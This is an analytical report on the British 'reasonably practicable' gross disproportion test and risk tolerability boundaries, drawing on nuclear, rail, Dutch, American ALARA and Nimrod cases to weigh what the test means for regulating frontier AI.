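- Ireland's utilities regulator has made its method compulsory. UKOPA reports that a company must show a ratio of at least 2 before it can refuse a measure, and needs a "robust justification" for refusing at any ratio below 10. The value of a life in the calculation must be at least €3.1 million.
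- BP used fixed sums in a scheme published in 1994, which it has since revised. Rushton reports that BP considered a measure worthwhile if it cost less than $1 million per life saved and not worthwhile above $10 million, except in extraordinary circumstances. Between the two it looked at other issues. The bands did not change with the level of risk people faced beforehand.
- The Ministry of Defence keeps the gross disproportion test but counts more as a cost. The definition in MOD (2019) includes any loss of defence capability along with money and other resources.

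The Irish rule seems the most useful model of these. It sets a clear minimum, and between 2 and 10 it requires the company to explain its decision without predetermining the outcome.

Goose (2006), in *Gross Disproportion, Step by Step*, tried to replace judgement with a formula. Goose worked at HSE but was giving a personal view. In the simplest version, a site gets a score of 1, 2 or 3 on each of three questions:

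- How bad is the average accident? The score rises at 10 deaths and again at 100.
- How risky is the site? The score rises at 0.0001 expected deaths a year and again at 0.001.
- How variable are the accidents? The score rises when the worst one would kill 10 times as many people as the average, and again at 100 times.

The assessor multiplies the scores and adds 3 to get a required factor between 4 and 30. One of Goose's examples is a chlorine plant where the average accident would kill 2.5 people and the worst 4,515, with 0.0066 expected deaths a year. The plant scores 1, 3 and 3, so the factor is 12.

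The plant's two large storage tanks, assessed on their own, get a factor of 21. This is higher than the factor for the whole plant, even though the tanks account for less than half of the expected deaths, because the many small accidents elsewhere on the site bring down the average. Goose preferred a smoother version of the formula, which gives about 12 for the plant and 10 for the tanks. HSE never adopted either version as a general rule. The example suggests one reason for caution, which is that a formula can look objective and still depend on where the assessor draws the boundary of the site.

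Radov and colleagues object to the multipliers themselves. They accept that money values leave out some important effects, and that risks close to an intolerable level deserve extra weight. But they think a multiplier is an arbitrary way to allow for these concerns, and that other public services would not regard even a factor of 2 as good practice when a risk is well understood and extremely low. The extra money a multiplier requires might save more lives elsewhere. This objection is strongest when the dutyholder is spending public money, because there is no particular reason to expect a private company that refuses a safety measure to spend the savings on saving lives elsewhere.

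They also point out that Britain had no official value of a life in 1949. Any value Asquith had in mind was almost certainly much lower than today's, so a cost that is proportionate now might have seemed grossly disproportionate to him. Nobody can check this argument, because Asquith gave no figure. A higher VPF also doesn't make risk estimates more accurate, and their inaccuracy is a large part of the reason for having a margin.

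The nuclear figures may change soon. According to Parallel Parliament, the government told Parliament in March 2026 that an independent panel would review how regulators and industry interpret the boundaries, and that regulators would revise their guidance.

### A £6 million example

Suppose a measure costs £6 million over 20 years and prevents 0.05 expected deaths a year. That is one expected death over the period, so the CPF is £6 million. With an illustrative VPF of £2 million, the ratio of CPF to VPF is 3.

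Now suppose the measure protects 50,000 members of the public and reduces each person's annual risk of death from 2 in a million to 1 in a million. These people are close to the broadly acceptable region, where Locke's factor is 2. The ratio is higher than 2, so the dutyholder may refuse the measure.

If the measure instead protects 1,000 people and cuts each person's annual risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, it still prevents 0.05 deaths a year at the same cost. But these people start at the boundary of the unacceptable region, where the factor is 10. The dutyholder must adopt the measure because the ratio of 3 is well below that factor.

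An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would treat the two cases as identical. Under the British test, the dutyholder has to pay up to £20 million to prevent a death in the smaller group but only up to £4 million in the larger one. The usual reason for the difference is fairness. Each person in the smaller group starts with 50 times as much risk as each person in the larger one, and a company could not justify leaving them at that risk on the grounds that there are only 1,000 of them.

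The example leaves out discounting, which would not change either decision. At HSE's rates, the ratio would be about 3.5 if the dutyholder paid everything at the start and about 2.5 if it spread the cost evenly. The example also leaves out societal risk, which might matter more. If the 50,000 people all lived near one chemical tank and a single explosion could kill thousands of them, HSE would give more weight to the consequences and could well expect a factor above 2.

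### When the estimates are poor

HSE expects a dutyholder to test whether changing the assumptions in its calculation changes the answer, particularly if it is using the calculation to show that it doesn't need to do more. In UKOPA's borderline case, the operator should check that its assumptions err on the side of safety before it decides against the slabs.

HSE warns its major-hazard inspectors that estimates of how often an accident will happen may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. If the £6 million measure prevented ten times as many deaths as the dutyholder thought, the ratio would be 0.3 and both groups would be entitled to it. If it prevented a tenth as many, the ratio would be 30 and the dutyholder could probably refuse it in both cases. A required factor of 10 is only just large enough to cover an error that HSE considers normal, and a factor of 2 is far too small.

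This is one reason why HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument for refusing a measure. Another is that some consequences cannot sensibly be given a monetary value. Radov and colleagues mention the effect that a major nuclear accident would have on the rest of the industry and on energy policy. Analysts may also be tempted to adjust the inputs until the ratio comes out right. Rushton quoted William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the American EPA, who compared risk data to a captured spy who will say anything if tortured for long enough.

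ONR wants the core of the case to be an argument in words that explains what more the dutyholder could do and why it shouldn't do it. A ratio can support the second part of that explanation. Miller (2019), in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, goes further and concludes that only a well-reasoned argument can make the case legally sound, partly because predictive methods have serious limits.

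HSE's major-hazard inspectors apply a separate rule, the precautionary principle, when there is good reason to think that serious harm to many people might occur, even if it is unlikely, and the science is too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out a measure with confidence. A "plausible causal hypothesis" is reason enough, even without an accident record. In such cases, HSE expects the dutyholder to adopt any measure that looks reasonable on its face. This removes the need for a ratio, but inspectors still have to decide what looks reasonable.

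## Does the British test work without fixed risk limits?

The British test works only partly without fixed risk limits. An inspector can use the gross disproportion test to decide which safety measures a company must pay for, but the test does not limit the risk that remains afterwards. British regulators take that limit from a separate set of numbers, most of which are not law.

### A rule with no ceiling

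The calculation in the last section comes down to one rule. A company may refuse a safety measure only if:

cost > F × V × deaths avoided

Here F is the required disproportion factor and V is the value of preventing a fatality, so F × V is the most that a company must spend to prevent one death. If F is 10 and V is £2 million, that is £20 million.

The rule ranks measures by value for money and sets a cut-off. The risk left over at the end does not appear in it.

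Suppose each of a factory's 100 workers has a 1 in 100 chance of dying in an accident each year, so one dies per year on average. Engineers know of only one way to make the factory safer, which would halve the risk and cost £12 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company has to spend up to £10 million a year to avoid half a death a year, so it may refuse. It would then pass the test even though its workers still face ten times the maximum risk HSE thinks a worker should bear.

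A second factory also has 100 workers, but each has only a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a year. Someone finds a way to halve this risk for £150 a year. Even with a factor of 2, the company has to spend up to £200, so it fails the test if it refuses, while the first factory passes despite being 10,000 times as dangerous.

This is a sensible way to decide where to spend the next pound, but it does not settle whether either factory should be open. If engineers know of no measure that would reduce the risk, there is nothing to weigh, and any level of risk passes the test. This matters for frontier AI because a developer could adopt every known safeguard and still have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe.

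A higher factor only moves the cut-off. If F were 20, the first company could refuse any measure that cost more than £20 million a year. The test would guarantee a ceiling on risk only if F were infinite above some level of risk, which would amount to an absolute limit.

### Could closing down count as a safety measure?

One way to make the test work without fixed limits is to treat closing the factory as another possible safety measure. Closing the first factory would avoid one death a year, so the company would have to close it unless closure cost more than £20 million a year.

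This does produce a ceiling, but the ceiling rises with the value of the business. If an activity is worth B pounds a year, the test allows it to cause up to B ÷ (F × V) deaths a year. A business worth £1 billion a year could continue to cause 50 deaths a year. The most valuable technology would get the highest limit, and that limit would depend on whose estimate of the technology's value the regulator accepted.

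It is also unclear whether British regulators use the test in this way. Fingleton notes that the test does not explicitly include an activity's wider benefits, although regulators have sometimes relied on the word "trouble" to consider them when judging whether a nuclear plant should keep running.

The power to stop a dangerous activity mostly comes from rules other than the reasonable practicability test. Under section 22 of the 1974 Act, an inspector can prohibit an activity that involves a risk of serious personal injury, even if the company has not broken the law. Nobody may run a nuclear installation without a licence from ONR. Neither rule requires a cost comparison. But every hazardous industry involves some risk of serious injury, so inspectors still need an idea of how much risk is unacceptable.

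### Prices are not limits

The test already contains two numbers, the value of preventing a fatality (V, or VPF) and the disproportion factor (F). Only their product affects the result, so a factor of 10 with a VPF of £1 million leads to the same decisions as a factor of 5 with a VPF of £2 million.

In most cases British inspectors don't write down the product F × V, but any regulator's decisions imply a value for it. If an inspector makes a company adopt a measure that costs £15 million per death prevented, and lets it refuse another at £25 million in similar circumstances, then F × V lies between the two. An inspector whose decisions don't fit any single range is treating companies inconsistently.

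Still, V and F are prices, not limits on risk, so someone who claims that the British test needs no risk limit can consistently accept both.

The way regulators choose F is a problem for that claim. HSE's major-hazard inspectors take F from a scale that runs between the two risk boundaries, so they would lose the scale if HSE abolished the boundaries. A flat factor, such as the 10 that pipeline operators use, avoids this problem but gives no extra protection to a person who already faces a high risk.

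### Where the three regions came from

The boundaries, like the best-known disproportion factors, go back to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in his 1987 report that HSE publish guidelines on the "tolerable levels of individual and social risk" from nuclear power. HSE responded in 1988 with *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, which it revised in 1992. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme to every industry.

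The scheme has three regions. In the unacceptable region, the risk is too high whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances. In the tolerable region, people tolerate the risk for the activity's benefits, as long as the company has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. In the broadly acceptable region, the legal duty still applies, but regulators do not normally press for further reductions.

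ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft of the guidance its inspectors use, repeats HSE's boundaries for individuals and adds a pair for large nuclear accidents:

| Annual risk | Unacceptable above | Lower boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
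| Accident at a nuclear site that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

HSE based these figures mainly on the risks people already tolerated, not on a theory of acceptable risk. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year was about the most that any large group of workers ordinarily faced. HSE set the figure for the public ten times lower because other people impose the risk on them. It justified the lower boundary by comparing it with the average chance of dying from any cause, about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime, and with the small risks that people accept from gas and electricity at home.

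This is a reasonable way to set limits for familiar hazards, but it has become outdated. The upper boundary for workers is now more than 100 times the average worker's risk of a fatal accident. The method also depends on a record of what people have tolerated, which does not exist for AI catastrophes.

Another weakness of the figure for large nuclear accidents is that it covers any accident that kills 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, so the same number applies whether an accident would kill 100 people or 100,000. It also applies to each site separately. If ten sites each had a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of such an accident, the national risk would be about 1 in 10,000 a year without any site crossing the boundary. Fingleton makes a related complaint about the defence and decommissioning sectors, where no single body has a duty to reduce risk across all sites together.

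### How firm are the boundaries?

ONR distinguishes goal-based duties, which usually rest on a test of reasonableness, from prescriptive ones such as a fixed dose limit. British nuclear plants must meet both. The law sets absolute limits on radiation dose of 20 millisieverts a year for a worker and 1 millisievert a year for a member of the public.

The boundaries for accidents are less firm. ONR compares its accident targets to reference levels and traces them to arguments at public inquiries and to official policy statements. In the 2026 draft, it adds that its risk framework has "no legal status" and is not by itself a basis for inspectors to recommend any particular action.

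ONR expects every plant to stay below the upper boundary, but an old plant may exceed it because it was built to earlier standards or has deteriorated. ONR's inspectors can let such a plant keep running if the operator shows that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce it as soon as it reasonably can. Otherwise, the inspectors should consider shutting the plant or restricting its operation.

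So even the upper boundary depends partly on the relative test, but crossing it changes the default. A plant below the boundary can keep operating indefinitely once no reasonably practicable improvements remain. Above the boundary, its operator must justify keeping it open, and showing that nothing more is practicable allows it to continue only temporarily.

It probably makes sense that the firm limits are on doses and the soft ones are on accidents, because a company can measure a worker's dose with a badge but can only estimate the chance of an accident. HSE warns that the estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that the true probability was 2 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. Any limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe would have the same problem.

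Operators can also manipulate annual figures. Suppose a month-long repair exposes people near a plant to danger at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year. Their risk over that month is about 1 in 12,000, so if the rest of the year is safe, the annual total stays below the boundary for the public. ONR tells inspectors not to accept a short duration as the only justification, and to be wary of operators who keep extending the dangerous period.

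### How one in a million became 0.02 millisieverts

A single risk limit can generate others, and this has happened with the lower boundary.

Radiation specialists usually assume that every dose, however small, carries some risk of fatal cancer, and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose. They call this the linear no-threshold model. It puts the added risk of death at 5% per sievert, the standard unit of radiation dose. To find the dose that carries a one-in-a-million risk, ONR divides one by the other:

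0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 millisieverts

ONR made 0.02 millisieverts a year its objective for the dose that anyone outside a nuclear site receives from normal operation. The same arithmetic gives a risk for other doses that Fingleton mentions:

| Annual dose (millisieverts) | What it represents | Implied risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Legal limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2.7 | Average dose in Britain from all sources | 1 in 7,400 |
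| 1 | Legal limit for the public | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.3 | Highest recommended planning figure for one source | 1 in 67,000 |
| 0.02 | ONR's objective for the public | 1 in 1 million |

Almost all of the average dose comes from nature and medical treatment. On this arithmetic, the average dose carries a risk above HSE's unacceptable boundary for the public, although that boundary was never meant for natural radiation. In Cornwall, where radon gas seeps from the ground, the average dose is 8.3 millisieverts. A single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 millisieverts, four times the annual objective.

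Fingleton concludes that the objective is far too strict. The UK government agrees, and says the objective leads regulators to impose upgrades that bring no health benefit. Both rely heavily on the comparison with everyday radiation. That comparison is not conclusive, because the fact that people can't avoid natural radiation does not entitle a company to add to it. The government's claim that a reduction in dose has no benefit at all is also in some tension with the linear model, which it accepts.

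A better argument is that operators can use the gross disproportion test itself to decide when to stop reducing risk, without a lower boundary. Cutting someone's annual dose from 0.1 to 0.02 millisieverts reduces their risk of death by 4 in a million. At HSE's current value of about £2.26 million per death, this is worth around £9 a year. With a disproportion factor of 2, a company should spend up to £18 a year for each person it protects, or £18,000 a year if 1,000 people receive the full reduction. An operator that did this calculation would refuse any upgrade costing millions.

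The lower boundary saves regulators and companies from doing calculations that would nearly always show that no further safety measure is required. The relative test could therefore replace this boundary, with some extra paperwork, but not the upper one, because this kind of calculation never shows that an activity must stop.

### Recommendation 6 and the expert panel

Fingleton wanted the government, not the regulators, to decide how much risk is tolerable in the nuclear industry. He argued that this is a judgement about how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear power, and that regulators have had to make it because ministers did not. Recommendation 6 of his review asked the government to define tolerable risk by June 2026 and revisit the definition periodically.

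The second part of the recommendation has more legal force. Ministers would direct ONR and the Environment Agency to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as low enough, unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". Fingleton considered going further with a "safe harbour", a fixed dose below which a company would automatically have done enough, but decided that this presumption would be sufficient.

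At present, a company with a very low risk must still adopt a cheap improvement if it finds one, but under the presumption it could usually decline. A review that set out to restore the words "reasonably practicable" would have made the end of the duty depend more on a fixed number, because a number is the simplest way to tell companies when they have done enough.

In its March 2026 reply, the government promised an independent expert panel instead of defining the terms directly. The panel would examine how the nuclear industry applies the three regions and clarify the terms. It would not reconsider the linear model, the legal dose limits or the framework itself. Regulators would take its advice into account in their guidance, and ministers would do more if they were not satisfied with the result. The panel was due to report by June.

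ONR did not wait for it. In a consultation document published on 27 July, ONR (2026) proposed raising the off-site figure from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year, and the figure for site employees who do not work with radiation from 0.1 to 0.5. It also proposed renaming the lower boundary from "basic safety objective" to "regulatory focus level", to make clear that the number guides inspectors and is not a target for companies.

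ONR based the 0.1 millisievert figure on the doses around existing sites, how accurately anyone can measure them, what modern designs achieve and what the radiation regulations require, rather than dividing a tolerable risk by 5% per sievert. At 5% per sievert, the new figure corresponds to a risk of 5 in a million, but the draft keeps a lower boundary of one in a million for deaths from accidents. An accident risk of 2 in a million could therefore attract an inspector's attention while a routine radiation risk more than twice as high did not. There may be good reasons for this, such as the uncertainty of the linear model at very low doses, but ONR does not give them.

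ONR said in July that it would update the framework once it had the panel's findings. The delay to "risk definitions" that Wangmo reported on 30 September fits the panel's June deadline, so the panel had apparently not delivered its findings by then.

### The case for having no limits

Some safety engineers think that regulators would do better without fixed risk boundaries. In Australia, Richard Robinson and Gaye Francis of the consultancy R2A have argued that the statutory duty differs from ALARP as engineers usually practise it. In the usual method, an engineer estimates the risk, compares it with a target, and stops considering further precautions once the risk is below the target. Under the Australian statute, the engineer should start by listing every possible precaution, then look for a good reason not to take each one.

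They are right about the danger of starting with a target. A company that calculates a risk of one in two million may never notice that a £50 lock would halve it, and its calculation may be wrong. Recommendation 6 would make this failure easier to defend in law. But their objection is mainly to the lower boundary, below which people can stop reducing risk. It does not address the dangerous factory that has no affordable precautions left. The Australian definition of "reasonably practicable" sets no upper limit on risk either, so the factory could also pass there unless the regulator counted closure as a precaution.

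British rail guidance is a more practical example. *Taking Safe Decisions*, published by the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, advises companies to ask whether a further measure is reasonably practicable. It does not require them to show that their total risk is below a fixed limit, but it still uses a monetary value of preventing a fatality (VPF).

This seems to work, but railways are an easy case. They have long accident records, their risk to passengers is already very low, and nobody is proposing to close the network for safety reasons. An upper boundary is for deciding whether a risk is too high to allow at all, and that question hardly ever comes up for railways. Their experience is therefore little evidence that the test would work for an industry that might be too dangerous to operate.

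Defenders of the British framework also reply that the figures are only guides, which is mostly correct in law. Fingleton answers that operators and regulators treat them as targets anyway, and he points to their old name, "objective", and to ONR's statement that they reflect "modern standards and expectations". The history supports him. In 2006 the nuclear inspectorate lowered its dose objectives because companies had done better than the objectives required and average doses had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

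The new name may reduce this pressure, but the number will still matter because, under the draft, inspectors should not seek further improvements once a plant is below the level. The company's legal duty continues below it, but there is little chance that anyone will enforce that duty, so for most practical purposes the level is a limit on it.

ONR has one kind of ceiling that starts from a description rather than a number. An operator should show that it has "practically eliminated" any sequence of events that could lead to a large or early release of radioactive material. A large release would require protective action without limits in time or area, and an early release happens before that protection can take effect. The operator must show either that the sequence is physically impossible or that safety measures make it extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence".

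This is the most promising model for a regulator that wants to rule out a catastrophe without choosing a probability. The first route, showing that the catastrophe is physically impossible, needs no number. The second still requires someone to decide what is low enough, because ONR asks for evidence of "extremely low" frequencies. ONR also concedes that the full demonstration may not be proportionate for every facility. An AI developer could rarely use the first route, because it is hard to show that a general-purpose model is physically unable to do something.

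### The Dutch limit

The Netherlands sets its risk limit in law, and the limit applies whatever it costs to meet. Near a chemical plant or similar site, the annual chance that an accident would kill a person who stayed permanently at a given home, school or hospital may not exceed one in a million.

One in a million, the level above which Dutch law forbids any increase in risk to an individual, is also the British lower boundary, below which inspectors no longer press for reductions. For an accident that kills 100 or more people, the traditional Dutch guide value is 1 in 10 million a year, the same as ONR's lower boundary for nuclear sites. The guide value becomes a hundred times stricter for every tenfold increase in deaths, so it is 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Unlike the limit for individuals, it is not absolute, and local authorities can depart from it if they give reasons.

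The limits do not show that Dutch people are a hundred times safer. The Dutch calculation assumes someone who is always present and unprotected, which overstates the risk to a real resident. British companies must keep reducing risk below the upper boundary, so most of them are probably well below it. The Dutch limit gives neighbours and planners a clear answer, but by itself it gives a plant that meets it no reason to improve. That reason has to come from other duties, including the European rule that operators of major-hazard sites must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents.

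The Dutch can work with a strict limit partly because distance is an effective safety measure. If a plant is too dangerous for the houses next to it, the authorities can refuse permission for the houses, or the plant can go somewhere else. A developer can't use distance to protect the public from a widely available AI model, so an equally strict limit could force the developer to withhold the model.

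### Three questions instead of one

Radiation protection avoids choosing between the two approaches. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose system most countries follow, has three principles:

- **Justification.** Nobody should adopt a practice that exposes people to radiation unless it does more good than harm.
- **Optimisation.** Doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account.
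- **Limitation.** No individual's dose may exceed a fixed limit.

The British test is a version of the second principle, optimisation, with a heavier weight on safety. The dangerous factory shows why it is incomplete without the other two. Optimisation alone would let the factory stay open because improving it costs too much. Limitation would stop it from exposing its workers to such a risk, and justification would require considering whether anyone needs what it makes.

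Limitation also protects people whom an overall weighing of costs and benefits might sacrifice. A practice can do far more good than harm in total, and have no affordable improvements left, while most of the harm falls on a few people who get none of the good. A limit on each person's risk prevents this, but it doesn't prevent a small risk to a very large number of people, which is closer to what many people fear from AI.

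The American proposal to abolish ALARA would keep the third principle, dose limits, but drop the second, optimisation. British law outside radiation does roughly the opposite, imposing a strong duty to optimise alongside limits that mostly have no legal force.

The British test also does not generally require a company to justify the activity itself. A company that builds a chemical works has to make it as safe as reasonably practicable, but it does not have to persuade HSE that the country needs the chemical. Nuclear power does have a formal justification process, but Fingleton wants to drop it for new light-water reactors, the most common type, because he thinks other stages of approval already serve the purpose. That may be true of a technology that governments have been approving for seventy years. An AI law that copied only the words "reasonably practicable" would include neither the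 limits nor the earlier decision that the activity is worth its risks.

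## How well has the test worked in practice?

The gross disproportion test has failed both by being too strict and by being too lax. Nuclear companies have adopted design changes that protected hardly anyone, while the Ministry of Defence accepted a claim that an aircraft was safe enough, though its safety case had not established this. On the railways, the test produced a defensible answer, but ministers overrode it.

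These cases overrepresent the test's failures because they come from inquiries that follow disasters and reviews that follow complaints. When a company fits a valve because of the test and the valve prevents an accident, nobody investigates. So the cases are better evidence of how the test goes wrong than of how often it does.

### The nuclear ratchet

Fingleton's review of nuclear regulation contains the fullest case that the test demands too much. Fingleton found that the test sometimes works as a "ratchet" that pushes risks and doses ever lower, even where the benefit is negligible.

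Standards ratchet upward through relevant good practice. A company designs a plant with a safeguard that earlier plants lacked, and inspectors start to treat the safeguard as good practice. The next company copies it because that looks like the easiest way to get approval. The standard has risen without any increase in risk. Companies short of experienced staff are especially likely to follow the guidance to the letter, since they lack the expertise to argue for anything else. HSE assumes that whoever established a good practice weighed its cost, but perhaps nobody weighed it if a company adopted the practice to avoid an argument.

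Fingleton's main example is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted to ONR for a design assessment. Its spent fuel pool was on the operating deck, as is standard for this type of reactor. Some inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre lift limit at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. The alternatives they raised included a second lifting system, a major redesign of the building, and a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. Fingleton considers these grossly disproportionate and says some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design. By this account, the test led to the right decision, but only after Hitachi-GE had spent a lot of time and money defending the design.

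The same reactor acquired high-efficiency air filters on the exhausts from its radioactive waste building and fuel handling area. Fingleton calls this an expensive change that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the limit for the public, the reduction is 0.0001 millisieverts a year. On the linear model, this lowers a person's annual risk of death by 5 in a billion, which is worth about a penny at HSE's current value. Even if 100,000 people received the full reduction and the disproportion factor were 10, Hitachi-GE would have had to spend only about £11,000 a year. It could probably have refused the filters under existing law, unless they also helped in an accident, which Fingleton does not discuss.

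The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for a proportionate approach to earthquake protection at a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months.

Fingleton gives no cost for either reactor dispute. He also gives no references for the case studies, because he wanted people to speak openly. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the inspectors had reasons he left out. Hitachi abandoned its British project in 2020, and nobody built the reactor or bought the filters.

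Recommendation 7 of the review is meant to stop the ratchet by changing who decides what counts as good practice. Regulators would rewrite their guidance around broad principles, and companies would identify the practices that apply to their own plants, including some from other hazardous industries. Inspectors could still challenge these choices, in proportion to the risk. The change would have helped Hitachi-GE by letting it cite boiling water reactors abroad, but it could also let a company pick the most lenient precedent available. That danger is greater in a young industry such as frontier AI, where the only precedents may be the habits of a few competitors.

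### How regulators, unions and critics replied

The nuclear regulator, ONR, mostly agreed with the diagnosis. ONR (2025) welcomed the final report and said it was ready to remove unnecessary burdens while maintaining rigorous standards. Two months earlier, Grant (2025) had conceded on ONR's behalf, in *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report*, that companies seldom challenge its decisions, although it publishes procedures for doing so. An independent review of ONR's culture had praised its professionalism but found a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion.

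Regulators and companies also helped write the UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), which came out two days after Fingleton's report. It reminds both sides that the duty does not mean eliminating risk at any cost. It suggests that companies should need less evidence when a risk is hard to distinguish from everyday risks, and warns that engineers can pile one cautious assumption on another until they lose sight of the actual risk.

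Prospect, a union that represents nuclear professionals and the staff of their regulators, rejected the charge of "systemic regulatory failure". Its *Time to stop talking and start acting* (2025) says that an unstable investment climate is a bigger obstacle than regulation, and that regulators are short of staff because they don't pay market rates. Prospect has an obvious interest in saying so, but the staffing point fits Fingleton's own evidence. An inspector with little time or experience will find it safer to ask for more than to agree that a company has done enough. The union also wants the government to define proportionality, so it does not think the present test is clear.

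In its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025), Stop Sizewell C, which campaigns against a new power station in Suffolk, describes nuclear regulation as already proportionate on the whole.

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that Fingleton calls regulators too cautious without letting readers check why he thinks so. They also object that he never compares nuclear power with its alternatives, which they consider cheaper and faster, and that he leaves out the risk of rare but very severe accidents.

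Their complaint about checking is justified. The missing comparison affects Fingleton's argument about delay, though not whether the air filters were worth buying. His estimate of the emissions from each year's delay assumes that gas would replace the late reactor. If wind farms would supply some of the missing power, delay would cause fewer emissions than he estimates, and caution would do less harm than he says.

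### America's plan to drop ALARA

American companies have the same complaint about ALARA, a milder rule. On 1 July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a proposal to drop it, after President Trump ordered the agency to reconsider the principle.

The NRC argues in the proposed rule that companies have often applied such standards "without a reasonable stopping point". People came to expect a plant to use any available way of reducing a dose, however small the reduction. Companies differ widely in what they will spend to avoid radiation, but they generally spend well above the NRC's own figure of $5,200 per person-rem (one person receiving 10 millisieverts). On the linear model, that amount comes to about $10 million for each death prevented, roughly an ordinary American value of a statistical life with no disproportion factor added.

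American companies overspent under a rule that lacks the word "grossly", which is evidence against blaming that word for the British ratchet. Fear of punishment is a likelier cause, and the NRC says that the threat of enforcement encourages companies to reduce doses by rote.

In 2021 the NRC refused petitions to drop ALARA, on the grounds that a company could comply by taking reasonable measures and did not have to reach the lowest possible dose. It still reads the rule that way, but now thinks another clarification would not change how people behave.

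The NRC's proposed rule would replace ALARA with a series of fixed dose thresholds. In an example reported in Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), expected doses of 1, 5 and 50 millisieverts a year would trigger measures such as training, individual monitoring and a special extension of the dose limit. A company that stayed within the limits could use a cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to reduce a dose or accept it.

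The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says this does not lower the standard. In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, he stresses that the limits stay the same and that designers of new reactors need to know what the regulator expects. *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal* (McDermott, 2026) reports the industry's trade association as saying that plants would not let doses rise to the limits. Plants have a financial reason to keep doses lower, since work in high-radiation areas is slower and more expensive. Pursuing the lowest dose can also be dangerous. A worker in a respirator and full protective clothing moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress that does more harm than the radiation would have done.

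Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told McDermott that ALARA already allows trade-offs and that the NRC should improve it instead. Katy Huff, a former senior energy official, had expected the NRC to define "reasonable" and keep the principle.

The limit that would remain is loose. An American radiation worker may receive 50 millisieverts a year, compared with 20 in Britain. On the linear model, a year at the American limit adds a 1 in 400 risk of death, two and a half times HSE's unacceptable boundary for workers. Brumfiel reports that the proposal would let some workers receive 100 millisieverts in a single year if their five-year total stayed within 250. McDermott reports that the NRC once decided against adopting the stricter international limit partly because workers' actual doses were already lower. ALARA presumably helped keep those doses lower, so removing ALARA would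 weaken the case for leaving the limit alone. Kathryn Higley, who leads a scientific council on radiation protection, thinks the United States may need the international limit if ALARA goes.

The expected savings are also small, at $9.53 million a year for the whole industry. If the country's 90 or so power reactors got all of that, each would save about $100,000 a year. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist quoted by Nuclear News, thinks workers could cancel out these savings by demanding higher pay if their doses rose. The NRC expects most of the benefit to go to companies designing new reactors, but their savings are harder to estimate. On these numbers, ALARA was at worst a minor expense for existing plants.

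Public comments on the rule closed on 31 August 2026, after Nieh (2026) refused a senator's request for more time. The rule could take effect in early 2027, according to ASNT, an American society for industrial testing. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the fire most probably started when escaped fuel touched a very hot air duct. The fuel system and the duct had been dangerously close together for decades.

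The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case that should have found this. BAE Systems prepared most of it between 2001 and 2004, a team at the ministry completed it, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The safety case presented the aircraft's risks as tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, and treated the exercise as paperwork. He found that BAE had presented its work as complete without telling the ministry how many hazards it had left open or unclassified, and that QinetiQ had endorsed the work without checking it properly.

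One error shows why the disproportion factor did not help. The safety case rated a fuel leak as "improbable", meaning it might happen to one or two aircraft in the life of the fleet, but the RAF's board of inquiry found records of about 40 leaks a year. Over 30 years that would be 1,200 leaks, so the estimate was too low by a factor of several hundred. A disproportion factor of 10 cannot make up for an error that large, and in any case nobody compared the cost of a remedy with the risk.

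Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", to discourage authors from starting with the conclusion. He also wanted them to be short and written by the people who run the equipment instead of outside consultants. Fingleton asks for much the same in nuclear power, even though he worries about too much caution and Haddon-Cave about too little. A huge document can hide both unexamined hazards and safeguards that achieve nothing. ONR is now rewriting its guidance on safety cases to make it clearer (ONR, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026).

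### Assessments written to fit the answer

Nimrod was an extreme case of a familiar problem. *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* (2003), by HSE's research laboratory, lists ways that assessments go wrong, drawn from cases inspectors had met. One is doing the assessment to justify a decision the company has already made.

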